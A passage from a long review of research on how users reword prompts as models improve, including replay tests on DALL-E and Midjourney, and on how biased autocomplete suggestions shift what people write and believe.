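People new to prompting may adapt their wording too little. For *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people with little prompting experience try to improve a cooking chatbot built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The participants mostly gave it instructions as they would a person. They tended to avoid giving examples, although examples often worked well with GPT-3, and they tried changes as they thought of them instead of testing systematically. They also drew broad conclusions from single results, and some decided after one failure that the chatbot couldn't do what they wanted.

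This suggests that skill in prompting could protect people from narrowing their requests, because a user who knows several ways to rephrase a failed request can try again instead of dropping it or asking for something easier. The study was too short to show whether participants who gave up on an instruction also gave up the goal behind it.

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, tried to teach people the right wording. They gave 24 spreadsheet users an Excel add-in that sent typed requests to Codex, a version of GPT-3 adapted for writing code, then ran the code and displayed the result. For half the participants, the add-in also translated the code back into plain steps, such as "select rows where column Winner is New Orleans Saints", which they could edit and send again. The other half received general guidance, such as breaking the task into steps and saying what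 kind of answer they expected.

Seven of the 12 participants who saw the translated steps picked up vocabulary and phrasing from them, much as Zoltan-Ford's users had three decades earlier. A single example could change someone's next request. One participant with little programming experience said that the steps showed "what it wants me to say or what it understands the best". Another typed "rows where basement not zero" to find houses with basements, and said that this was less like actual language but that the system would understand it.

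Everyone completed all three tasks, and the translated steps did not reduce the number of attempts. On the hardest task, finding houses that met three criteria, participants with the steps needed 4.5 attempts on average and those without them needed 2.4, though the difference was not statistically significant. The steps seem to have helped in other ways. Participants who saw them were better at recognising a partly correct answer and building on it, and they said it was easier to check what the system had done.

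Liu and colleagues also classified how participants rewrote their requests. The most common label in both groups was "new intent", which covers a new strategy or a new reading of the problem. One participant first asked for the rows of houses that met the criteria and then for a column marking which houses met them. The goal stayed the same because the researchers had set the task. Participants specified which columns to use 104 times but removed a step from a request only six times in the whole experiment. They had little reason to settle for an easier question when the researchers expected an answer to the assigned one.

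Current models can handle tasks like these from an ordinary sentence, so users no longer need to write "basement not zero". Liu and colleagues expected that people would still struggle to find the right wording, because they would give better models harder tasks. In the study by Petridis and colleagues, engineers and designers wrote long, rigid briefs for AI agents, which is some evidence that Liu and colleagues were right.

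### Prompts from 2023 and 2025

Users seem to word ordinary requests more loosely than they used to. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had made public through ChatGPT's share function. They had two AI models label each prompt and then checked the labels themselves. Among prompts that asked for a task rather than information, the share that explicitly named the requested action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%.

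Prompts changed in other ways too. The number of sentence fragments rose from 42 to 89, and the number of prompts containing only pasted material, such as code or song lyrics, rose from 38 to 75. "Can you" requests became less common, and the share of prompts with "please" or another polite marker fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

Later messages in a conversation can rely on what came before, and the 2025 sample contained more of them. Šekrst and Karlić think this explains part of the drop in explicit prompts, but judging from their counts, it seems to explain very little. If the mix of first and later messages had stayed as it was in 2023, the share of explicit prompts would still have fallen by about 14 points. Among first messages alone, it fell from 67.6% to 55.4%. That comparison rests on fewer than 300 prompts from each year and has a margin of error of roughly ±8 points, so the direction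 of the change is more certain than its size.

Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have come to rely on the model to work out what they mean. Someone who might have typed "translate this to English" into ChatGPT in 2023 could type just "to English" in 2025, as they might to a colleague looking at the same page. If this is right, people now conform less to the machine's language than they did when Zoltan-Ford's users had to find phrases that the program accepted.

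The same prompts could also mean that users leave more decisions to the assistant, if the missing words would have changed what it does. "To English" omits only a verb that anyone could supply, so the assistant has nothing to decide. But when a user pastes in an essay without any instruction, the assistant's default determines whether it corrects the spelling, comments on the argument or rewrites the whole thing. Prompts containing only pasted material nearly doubled, though they still made up less than 8% of all requests in the 2025 sample. Some of the people who sent them may have had no preference, and they lose nothing by accepting the default.

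The measure can't distinguish between these cases, because "explicit" means only that the prompt names the action. "Eulogy for my dad, built on his letters about the hedge, with jokes and no consolation" would probably count as implicit because it has no verb for what the assistant should do, yet it leaves far less to the assistant's defaults than "Write a eulogy", which would count as explicit. The category is also hard to apply consistently. Šekrst and Karlić classify the prompt "All the code needed for my project transcendence cybernetic ascension" as explicit in one passage and use it to illustrate implicit prompts in another. They didn't calculate how often their annotators agreed.

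A better measure would count how many of the criteria in a user's stated goal appear in the prompt. It would also have to account for information the assistant already had. By 2025, ChatGPT could store a user's standing instructions and details from earlier conversations, so a user who typed three words might already have specified much of what they wanted.

The comparison also doesn't show that anyone changed their habits. ChatGPT gained many users between 2023 and 2025, and the newcomers may have written differently from the start. This is quite plausible if, as Zhu and colleagues argue, a user's phrasing settles early. More technical users may even have moved the other way. Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trend in a preliminary sample from Reddit communities where people discuss prompting, which fits how popular long prompts with roles, examples and detailed instructions are there.

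Finally, all 2,000 prompts come from conversations that users chose to share. People are more likely to share an exchange that succeeded or amused them, and what they find worth sharing may have changed over the two years as ChatGPT became less of a novelty. The woman with the hedge, for example, might well have sent her sister the link if she had asked for the speech she wanted and got it, but she would have had much less reason to share the conversation in which she asked for a standard eulogy and received one.

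## How much of a better result comes from the user's rewording

When a company releases a better model, its users' results usually improve. Part of the improvement comes from the new model doing more with the same prompts, and the rest comes from users changing their prompts once they see what the model can do. Comparing results before and after the release can't separate the two, because the model and the prompts change together.

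A *replay test* separates the effect of the user's rewording from the effect of the model by running prompts that people wrote for one model on another. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) used this test in two large experiments with image generators, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*.

### Copying a picture and designing a logo

In the two experiments, 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to copy a picture, such as an architectural photograph, by describing it to an image generator. In the summer of 2025, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief. One brief asked for a logo for Green Pine Brewery, a family business in Vermont, and required a pine tree, hops and barley. The researchers preregistered both experiments, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand.

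The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three OpenAI systems: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting of prompts. Participants didn't know which one they were using. They had 25 minutes to send at least ten prompts and earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was in the top fifth. The systems kept no memory of earlier prompts, so participants had to describe the whole picture each time. The researchers told them this, but many second prompts in the copying task still referred back to the first, which may be why scores dipped on the second attempt.

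The researchers scored the copies with CLIP, a neural network that converts images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar numbers. They generated ten images from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. Logos had no target, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge nearly 21 million pairs of logos against their briefs. They then converted the wins and losses into a strength score for each logo.

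Participants using DALL-E 3 did better than those using DALL-E 2, by 0.19 standard deviations for copying and 0.57 for logos. Their prompts were also about 24% longer for copying and 25% longer for logos, and changed less from one attempt to the next. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. Participants were randomly assigned a model without being told which one they had, so they must have been reacting to the pictures they got.

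### Running the prompts on the other model

For the replay, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3. The prompts were unchanged, so any improvement over DALL-E 2's images was due to the model (the *model effect*). They then compared these images with the ones DALL-E 3 made from its own group's prompts. The model was the same, so the difference was due to how the two groups had written their prompts (the *prompting effect*). They also ran the DALL-E 3 group's prompts on DALL-E 2 to check whether that group had simply learned to write prompts that work better on any model.

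The table gives the average scores relative to DALL-E 2 running its own group's prompts.

| Prompts from | Run on | Copying (similarity) | Logo (strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 group | DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 group | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.748 |
| DALL-E 3 group | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 | +0.8075 |
| DALL-E 3 group | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 | −0.0125 |

In the copying task, the model effect was 51% of the total gain and the prompting effect 48%. The researchers estimated the two separately, so they don't add up to exactly 100%. On DALL-E 2, the DALL-E 3 group's prompts had no significant advantage, so their longer descriptions helped only when the model could use them. In the logo task, the model effect was 92.7% of the gain and the prompting effect 7.2%, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

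"About half" is a rough figure. The reported significance level implies a 95% range of about 0.001 to 0.015 for the prompting effect in the copying task, or 6% to 90% of the gain. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that the replay was an exploratory addition to that experiment. They ran it in March and June 2024, and regenerated the images for the original pairings at the same time in case OpenAI had changed the models.

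Jahani and colleagues say the tasks differ because precise description matters more when there is a fixed target than when many different logos would do. This is plausible, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast. For copies, the prompting effect was about 0.09 standard deviations and the model effect about 0.10. For logos, they were about 0.04 and 0.53. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but adaptation's share was small in the logo task largely because DALL-E 3 was so much better at logos.

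The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit of rewording. The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, saw the brief but not what the participant had in mind. Someone who pictured a pine tree built out of hops, and reworded the prompt six times to get it, would score no higher unless the judge preferred that logo to one with an ordinary pine. People also compared about 19,000 pairs, but they disagreed so much on many briefs that the resulting scores were unstable. That much disagreement can make a small improvement from rewording hard to detect.

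Each participant used only one system, so the replay shows what users would lose by keeping their old prompts after an upgrade, but not how many would keep them. The artist who hid badly drawn paws in tall grass might keep asking for tall grass even after the system got better at drawing paws. Jahani and colleagues acknowledge that people who tune their prompts closely to one model may find it harder to adjust to the next.

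Other researchers can no longer repeat this replay through OpenAI's service. OpenAI wrote in its *Deprecation Reminder* that both models would shut down for developers on 12 May 2026, twelve days after the paper appeared, and Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* confirms that the company removed them. A replay test needs the old model as well as the old prompts, which is a good reason to run such tests on models with public weights.

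### When software rewrites the prompt

If rewording accounts for much of the gain, a company might try to do it for the user. OpenAI's service for developers did this by default with DALL-E 3. It sent each prompt to GPT-4, which usually added detail or rephrased it before passing it to the image model. Participants in the third group got this version without knowing that anything was changing their prompts.

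In the copying task, automatic rewriting cut the benefit of DALL-E 3 over DALL-E 2 by 58% (95% range 40% to 76%). GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without seeing the target picture, so the details it added were often wrong. In the logo task, rewriting raised the benefit by 3.2% (95% range −5.6% to 12.1%). According to the abstract, rewriting "can modestly improve performance" when it suits the task, but the logo result is also compatible with a modest loss.

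GPT-4 also changed 59% of the comparison group's prompts, though it generally changed them much less. OpenAI offered no way to turn rewriting off at the time, so the researchers put a hidden instruction, adapted from OpenAI's documentation, in front of every prompt in this group. It ended "DO NOT add any detail; just use it AS IS". The experiment therefore compared heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting, and the full loss from rewriting in the copying task may be higher than 58%.

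Hidden rewriting could also mislead users about what a model can do. A participant who asked for a bare white wall and got one with a window could reasonably conclude that DALL-E 3 was bad at bare walls, even though GPT-4 had added the window to the prompt. Outside an experiment, a user might then stop asking for bare walls. Jahani and colleagues did not test this, but they warn that badly aligned rewriting can limit what users discover about a model.

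### Whether a better model calls for more effort

Jahani and colleagues introduce their experiments with a small mathematical model of prompting, in which the quality of an output is

$$Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's capacity, $s$ is the user's skill at writing prompts and $x$ is the effort they put in. Quality rises with all three but never quite reaches 1, which would be a perfect copy. Each unit of effort costs $k$, so the user chooses $x$ to make $Q - kx$ as large as possible. More effort is worthwhile until the next bit of it costs as much as it adds, that is, until $\theta s\, e^{-\theta s x} = k$. The best effort is therefore

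$$x^{*} = \frac{\ln(\theta s / k)}{\theta s}$$

If an upgrade raises capacity from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, and the best effort changes from $x_1^{*}$ to $x_2^{*}$, the total gain is

$$\Delta Q = \underbrace{Q(\theta_2, x_1^{*}) - Q(\theta_1, x_1^{*})}_{\text{model effect}} + \underbrace{Q(\theta_2, x_2^{*}) - Q(\theta_2, x_1^{*})}_{\text{prompting effect}}$$

with the user's skill held constant. The replay estimates the middle quantity, $Q(\theta_2, x_1^{*})$, by giving the new model prompts written for the old one.

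In the preprint, Jahani and colleagues wrote that the best effort rises with the model's capacity. By their own formula, this is true only while $\theta s$ is below $e$ times $k$, or about $2.72k$. The slope shows why:

$$\frac{dx^{*}}{d(\theta s)} = \frac{1 - \ln(\theta s/k)}{(\theta s)^2}$$

A better model makes each unit of effort more productive, which is a reason to put in more, but it also brings the output closer to perfect, which leaves less to gain. Above the threshold, the second effect is larger and the user does best by working less. Doubling $\theta s$ can therefore raise the best amount of effort in one case and lower it in another.

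| | $k = 0.1$, $\theta s$ from 0.12 to 0.24 | $k = 0.05$, $\theta s$ from 0.2 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort, before and after | 1.52, then 3.65 | 6.93, then 5.20 |
| Quality, old model | 0.167 | 0.750 |
| Quality, new model with old effort | 0.306 | 0.9375 |
| Quality, new model with new effort | 0.583 | 0.875 |
| Model effect | 0.139 | 0.1875 |
| Prompting effect | 0.278 | −0.0625 |

In the right-hand column, the user could have reached a quality of 0.9375 by working as hard as before, but works less and gets 0.875. This is a sensible choice under the formula, because quality minus the penalty for effort is then 0.615 instead of 0.591.

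In the published version, Jahani and colleagues correct the claim and write only that the best effort "may change". But they still assume that $k$, the burden of effort, is close to zero, and the smaller $k$ is, the more users are above the threshold where adaptation lowers quality. They also argue that adaptation widens the gap between skilled and unskilled users by lifting the best results. For a small upgrade, the formula gives a widening gap only when $\theta s$ is above $e^2 k$, or about $7.4k$. Above that level, adaptation lowers everyone's quality, and the gap widens because skilled users lose the least. The experiments detected no widening in either task.

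The experimental results don't depend on any of this, because the replay compares the scores of actual images without using the formula. If anything, the copying task is evidence against combining the formula with a very low burden of effort, since participants with the better model wrote longer prompts and got better copies from them. Jahani and colleagues describe the formula as illustrative and also give a version for open-ended tasks, $Q = \ln(1 + (\theta + s)x)$, in which quality has no ceiling and the best level of effort always rises with capacity. For a small upgrade, adaptation's share of the gain is then $k/(\theta+s)$, which is tiny when the burden of effort is small. This agrees with the logo result, although a single estimate close to zero is weak support for the formula.

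### Midjourney users and their own pictures

Users can put less work into one part of a prompt and more into another, but both versions treat effort as a single quantity. In *Learning to Prompt*, Lin (2025) found users shifting their effort in this way when Midjourney released version 4 in November 2022. The 500 people studied had each written at least 50 prompts for each of versions 3 to 6, so the sample excludes anyone who tried Midjourney and gave up.

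With version 4, these users wrote "realistic" and "detailed" less often, because the new model's images had those qualities by default. They used more colour words and photographic terms such as "shutter speed", which it interpreted better than version 3 had. They also wrote more "a"s and "the"s as they moved from lists of keywords to sentences. The average prompt grew from 19.6 words to 22.9, and 2.2 of the 3.3 added words carried content. Dropping "realistic" is wording adaptation as long as the user still wants a realistic picture. A user who preferred the rougher look of version 3 would now have to ask for it.

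Lin then took 1,000 sessions from each version and ran the last prompt of each session on the other version. A session was a run of similar prompts by one user, presumably for one picture. Lin paired each version 3 prompt with a similar one from version 4, so that a robot, for example, would be compared with a robot. GPT-4o described all the images, and Lin measured how far apart the descriptions were in meaning. On average, changing only the prompt covered 73% of the distance from the old image to the new one, and changing only the model covered 20%. Lin attributes the remaining 7% to the two changes reinforcing each other.

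The 73% isn't comparable with the 48% from the copying task because it measures how much the content of the pictures changed, not how much they improved, although Lin calls it a share of "output improvements" in one passage. The paired prompts also came from different sessions, so the 73% includes differences that would arise even with the same version of Midjourney, such as when two people ask for a robot but describe different ones. Pairing version 3 sessions with other version 3 sessions would show how large these differences are. Without that comparison, the figure is best read as an upper limit on how much of the change came from people adapting to the new model.

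Lin also estimated what users gain by reacting to each image as it arrives. Using landscape sessions, Lin modelled prompting as a search in which users learn something about similar prompts from each image. Lin then simulated users who had to choose and order all their prompts in advance. They needed 313% more prompts, or about four times as many, to reach the real session's final prompt.

This calculation treats the last prompt as what the user wanted from the start. One of Lin's examples begins with a prompt for a close-up of a book cover on a beach on a rainy day. The next prompt drops the rain, and the one after that adds an hourglass in the sand. The prompts don't show whether the user wanted the hourglass all along. Lin's model counts the session as an efficient search either way, and doesn't account for the rain being dropped.

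### Where the goal came from

The copying experiment is good evidence that adapting to a model can help users reach a fixed goal. The target stayed on the screen throughout, participants had a financial reason to match it, and the DALL-E 3 group's rewording brought their images closer to it. This result challenges the view that every adjustment to a model is conformity.

But the fixed target also kept participants from doing what the woman with the eulogy did. If someone found a spiral staircase too hard to describe and asked for a straight one, their score fell. At home, they might decide that a straight staircase was fine and be pleased with the picture. The logo briefs specified only a few elements, which left more room for this, but the researchers scored the logos against the brief, not against what each participant had first pictured. Lin's users chose their own goals, but Midjourney's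 public channel recorded only their prompts.

Suppose the company behind the woman's assistant replayed her request on an older model and a newer one. Both would write about a retired bus driver who loved his garden, the newer one probably more gracefully, and the company would record a model effect. Neither eulogy would mention the hedge, because a replay starts from the prompt she sent, which left it out. To detect the omission, the company would have to score both eulogies against her stated goal, so replay is only one of several tools for detecting this kind of drift.

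## How suggested text changes what people write and think

A replay test starts with a finished prompt, but much AI-generated text reaches people mid-sentence. Phone keyboards suggest the next word, and email programs and word processors suggest the rest of the phrase. If the woman with the eulogy types "My father was" into such a program, it may add "a kind and generous man" before she gets to the hedge. This isn't strictly anticipatory conformity, because she hasn't made a request that she could have trimmed. But she sees the assistant default while she is deciding what to say. Experiments on suggested text measure how this affects people's words and, in some cases, their opinions.

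### Captions with a word missing

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to caption twelve photographs each on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the photographs, never showed any for another four, and showed them for the remaining four only when the software's confidence in its predictions was fairly high. The suggestions came from a small language model trained on other people's captions. The model had no access to the photographs, so it suggested words that captions usually contain.

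The researchers called a word predictable if it would have been among the keyboard's three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test whether or not the suggestions were shown, so they could compare captions from all three keyboards. Captions written without suggestions averaged 6.7 unpredictable words and 14.6 words in total. Those written with constant suggestions had about one fewer unpredictable word (95% range 0.7 to 1.6) and were slightly shorter, at 13.9 words.

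Arnold and colleagues think that writers sometimes replaced their own word with a suggested one, such as "man" for "hitter", and sometimes skipped a word. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" on the suggestion bar, tap it, and leave out "green". In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the keyboard would have offered a word too early in this way at least once. In an exploratory count, captions written with suggestions also had fewer adjectives, by roughly one for every three captions.

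Saving effort doesn't fully explain the result. If people had only wanted to type less, they would have written their shortest captions when they had to enter every letter themselves, but those captions were the longest. Arnold and colleagues didn't measure whether the shorter captions were worse, and they had asked participants for captions that were concise as well as specific and accurate. Participants liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they gave 206 votes to the one that always showed suggestions and 20 to the one that never did.

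Longer suggestions have a larger effect. In a doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) found that suggested phrases made writing more predictable than suggested words did, and that phrases with a positive slant made people write more positively.

### An essay about social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested writing suggestions on a matter of opinion, whether social media is good for society. They showed 1,506 Americans a mock-up of a Reddit discussion on the question and asked them to reply in at least five sentences. They randomly assigned 507 people to write unaided, 508 to write with an assistant that suggested text saying social media is good for society, and 491 to write with one that suggested text saying it is bad.

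The assistant, which ran on GPT-3, began to show a continuation letter by letter about a second and a half after a writer stopped typing. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another or carry on typing. A hidden instruction set which side the suggestions should support. Jakesch and colleagues first placed this instruction only at the start of the text, but when a writer argued firmly for the other side, the suggestions switched to that side too. They then added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

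A separate group of 500 people labelled the opinion in each sentence of the finished posts. Among participants who wrote unaided, 38% of sentences called social media bad for society and 28% called it good. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as this control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. If these figures are odds ratios, as is usual with the logistic regression that the researchers used, the favourable assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, and the critical assistant raised the share of critical sentences from 38% to about 55%.

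Few people let the assistant write the whole post. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, accepted 11.5% whole, and mixed their own words with suggestions in the rest. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten took more than three quarters of their post from the assistant.

Paid participants may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, so Jakesch and colleagues compared fast and slow writers. They scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good). The assistant moved the score by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences. Haste therefore explains at most part of the effect. However, the researchers couldn't assign people to write slowly, and slow writers may also have spent longer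 reading the suggestions.

After the task, participants answered a survey question on whether social media is good for society. In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved answers by a similar amount in the other direction. Attitudes shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations, while the opinions expressed in the posts shifted by about 0.5. Some of this gap probably arises because a single survey answer is a noisier measure than several labelled sentences. Even so, anyone who judged participants' opinions by their posts would have overestimated how much the assistant had changed those opinions.

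Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only after the task what they had thought before it, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. The assistant had slightly shifted those answers too.

Most participants noticed little bias in the assistant's suggestions and little influence on their own arguments. Only 10% of those whose views it supported thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it opposed. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second said it had inspired or changed their argument.

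### Standardised tests, fracking and a warning

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two later preregistered experiments by some of the same researchers. In these, 2,582 people wrote short essays on public questions, and their opinions again moved towards the assistant's position.

In the first experiment described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and some used an assistant based on GPT-3.5, whose suggestions of about 24 words favoured testing. Others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. The survey afterwards included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose. On a scale from 1 to 5, people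 who used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The fixed list had a weaker effect.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions also shifted. People choose whether to accept suggestions, so this group is not a random sample. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out more opposed to testing than average, which would make a shift in favour of testing harder to detect.

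The second experiment, with 1,097 people, fixed the main weakness of the social media study by measuring opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Their opinions moved from their earlier answers towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not.

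Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. The researchers had expected a warning to help, and they had some reason to think that ignorance of the bias was the problem. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions found them "reasonable and balanced".

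Warnings work in some other settings. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions if they had been led to see it as politically biased. The warning about suggested text may have failed because a suggestion that completes a writer's own sentence has no obvious author to distrust, whereas a reader can easily discount an argument from a chatbot with a name and a reputation. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

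The timing of a warning may matter too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on a classification task, in which participants who were told that an AI could be wrong were less likely to pick up its systematic mistakes. In the third experiment, though, the warning helped only once participants were working alone. They still followed the AI's wrong recommendations while these were on the screen. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need a warning alongside the biased suggestion.

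### Why opinions follow the text

Accepting text to save effort explains some of what people write, since the fastest writers in the social media experiment moved furthest towards the assistant's position. It doesn't explain the survey results, because ticking "yes" takes no more effort than ticking "no", and people who had accepted none of the suggested text also changed their answers.

Another explanation, self-perception theory, is that people infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written that social media keeps families in touch may conclude that they believe it. They may also change their opinion to avoid cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of being inconsistent. The people who accepted none of the biased suggestions seem to count against both theories, though they could have made the same points in their own words.

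In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that writers do this. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, and replayed each session so that the writers could explain what they had been thinking. Many had started reading suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas. They then spent much of their effort deciding whether they agreed with the suggestions, and the ideas they accepted set the direction for what they wrote next. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

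Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. When an assistant suggested a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text the writer had accepted. The suggestions continued the writer's own text, so some of these topics might have come up anyway.

In the testing experiment, autocomplete worked better than a fixed list of the arguments, which is some evidence that suggestions do more than bring arguments to mind. The comparison isn't decisive, because people saw the list before writing the essay, while the suggestions appeared throughout and fitted the sentence in progress. In the social media experiment, posts already leaned towards the assistant's view in the first sentence and stayed roughly the same distance from the control group's posts until the end. This is hard to explain if the assistant persuaded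 people gradually, one argument at a time.

Jakesch and colleagues also considered social pressure, since people sometimes act as if a computer's feelings could be hurt. Participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with the assistant.

The evidence therefore rules out saving effort as a complete explanation, and probably mere exposure to arguments too. It doesn't distinguish between self-perception, dissonance, and biased scanning, in which composing one side of a case makes its arguments easier to recall. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. To identify it, researchers would have to vary what people read separately from what they write, for example by showing everyone the same suggestions and letting only half of them write about the topic.

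### Indian writers and Western suggestions

In the opinion experiments, researchers gave the assistant a side to argue, but *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal et al., 2024) examines a bias the assistant already had. Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects chosen to bring out their cultural practices and values. Participants in one condition received AI suggestions as they typed, and those in the control condition wrote without AI.

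When they wrote with AI suggestions, Indian participants adopted more Western writing patterns. eWeek's *AI Writing Assistants Guilty of 'Cultural Stereotyping and Language Homogenization'* adds that Indian and American essays became more alike, and that Indian participants spent more time correcting suggestions to fit their own culture. The assistant therefore saved them less work than it did the Americans. When voice recognition software got speakers' words wrong, they faced a similar choice between extra effort and changing how they spoke.

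Agarwal and colleagues call the result "AI colonialism", but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that one assistant's defaults drew a modest number of writers towards American style in a single session. It doesn't show whether the Indian participants would write differently the next day, or think differently about the subjects they described. *Default Lock-In* (2026), a position paper, argues that better training data won't remove the problem, because the uneven distribution of computing power makes Western defaults the economical choice for developers.

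People may also approve of such changes. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers composed an opinion paragraph and then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases. Asked why, they said in about half of those cases that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Some of them were surely right, because many people have trouble putting their opinions into words. But their approval doesn't show that the AI left their opinions unchanged, and it makes them more likely to send the altered version.

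### Paying people to be different

How much people conform to suggested text also depends on their incentives. Most experiments pay participants the same whether or not their writing is distinctive, which gives them little reason to resist a fluent draft. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, changed the reward. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words, and in another, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini however they liked.

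Jo and Raghavan told some participants that they were competing with thousands of others and would earn a bonus for originality. The rest could earn one by meeting a standard of technical quality. To measure variety within a group, they compared every text with all the others. If $S(X_i, X_j)$ is the similarity of two texts and the group has $n$ members, the score for text $i$ is

$$Y_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} S(X_i, X_j)$$

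and a higher average score means that the group's texts were more alike. They repeated this with eleven measures of similarity, seven of which used neural networks that capture meaning or style.

Most participants who had the chatbot asked it for a complete draft at some point (91% for stories and 83% for pitches). The drafts closely resembled each other, and many of the stories opened with someone waking up. But people rarely submitted them unchanged. On the neural-network measures, the first drafts were 43% more similar to each other than the texts people submitted. In 19 of 28 tests, the submitted texts were still more alike than those written without AI.

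The reward for originality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of the seven neural-network measures. Most of the measures also showed more variety in the stories, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Participants paid for originality still used the chatbot but kept less of its text. In the median pitch, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the chatbot when the reward was for originality, compared with 87% when it was for quality. People writing stories for an originality bonus also spent up to 50% longer on their prompts, but this made little difference, so most of the variety seems to have come from their own editing. The technical quality of their writing was slightly lower.

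This suggests that conformity to a default isn't inevitable, though even the people with a reason to stand out wrote less varied text than those writing alone. One reward was also a contest for scarce prizes, while the other was open to everyone who met the standard, so competition itself may explain some of the difference.

Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows "the seed [of the idea] is mine". In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, everyone had up to five minutes to outline a story before the chatbot became available, and the AI-assisted stories still came out more alike in meaning and style. Outlining first didn't fully prevent this, though it may have helped; the experiment had no group without an outline for comparison.

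### A chatbot with no side to take

Chatbots that help people think through a decision don't usually argue for one answer. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether these conversations can still change what people consider important. They gave 200 American adults three dilemmas taken from Reddit, one at a time. In one, a person must choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. Participants wrote advice for each person and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

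Everyone dealt with the first and third dilemmas alone. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had told the models to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommended a decision or promoted a value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-generated text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

The questionnaire covers four broad groups of values. Openness to change ($OC$) and self-enhancement ($SE$), which includes achievement and power, concern a person's own interests. Conservation ($CO$), which includes tradition and security, and self-transcendence ($ST$), which includes care for others, concern relations with other people. Rahman and colleagues combined them into a measure of personal focus,

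$$F = \frac{4\,OC + 3\,SE}{7} - \frac{5\,CO + 5\,ST}{10}$$

where the weights are the numbers of questions in each group. Before calculating it, they subtracted each person's average rating, so that $F$ records which values matter more to someone and not how generously they fill in questionnaires. The effect of a conversation is the change in $F$ from the first dilemma to the second, minus the same change among people who read the fixed text.

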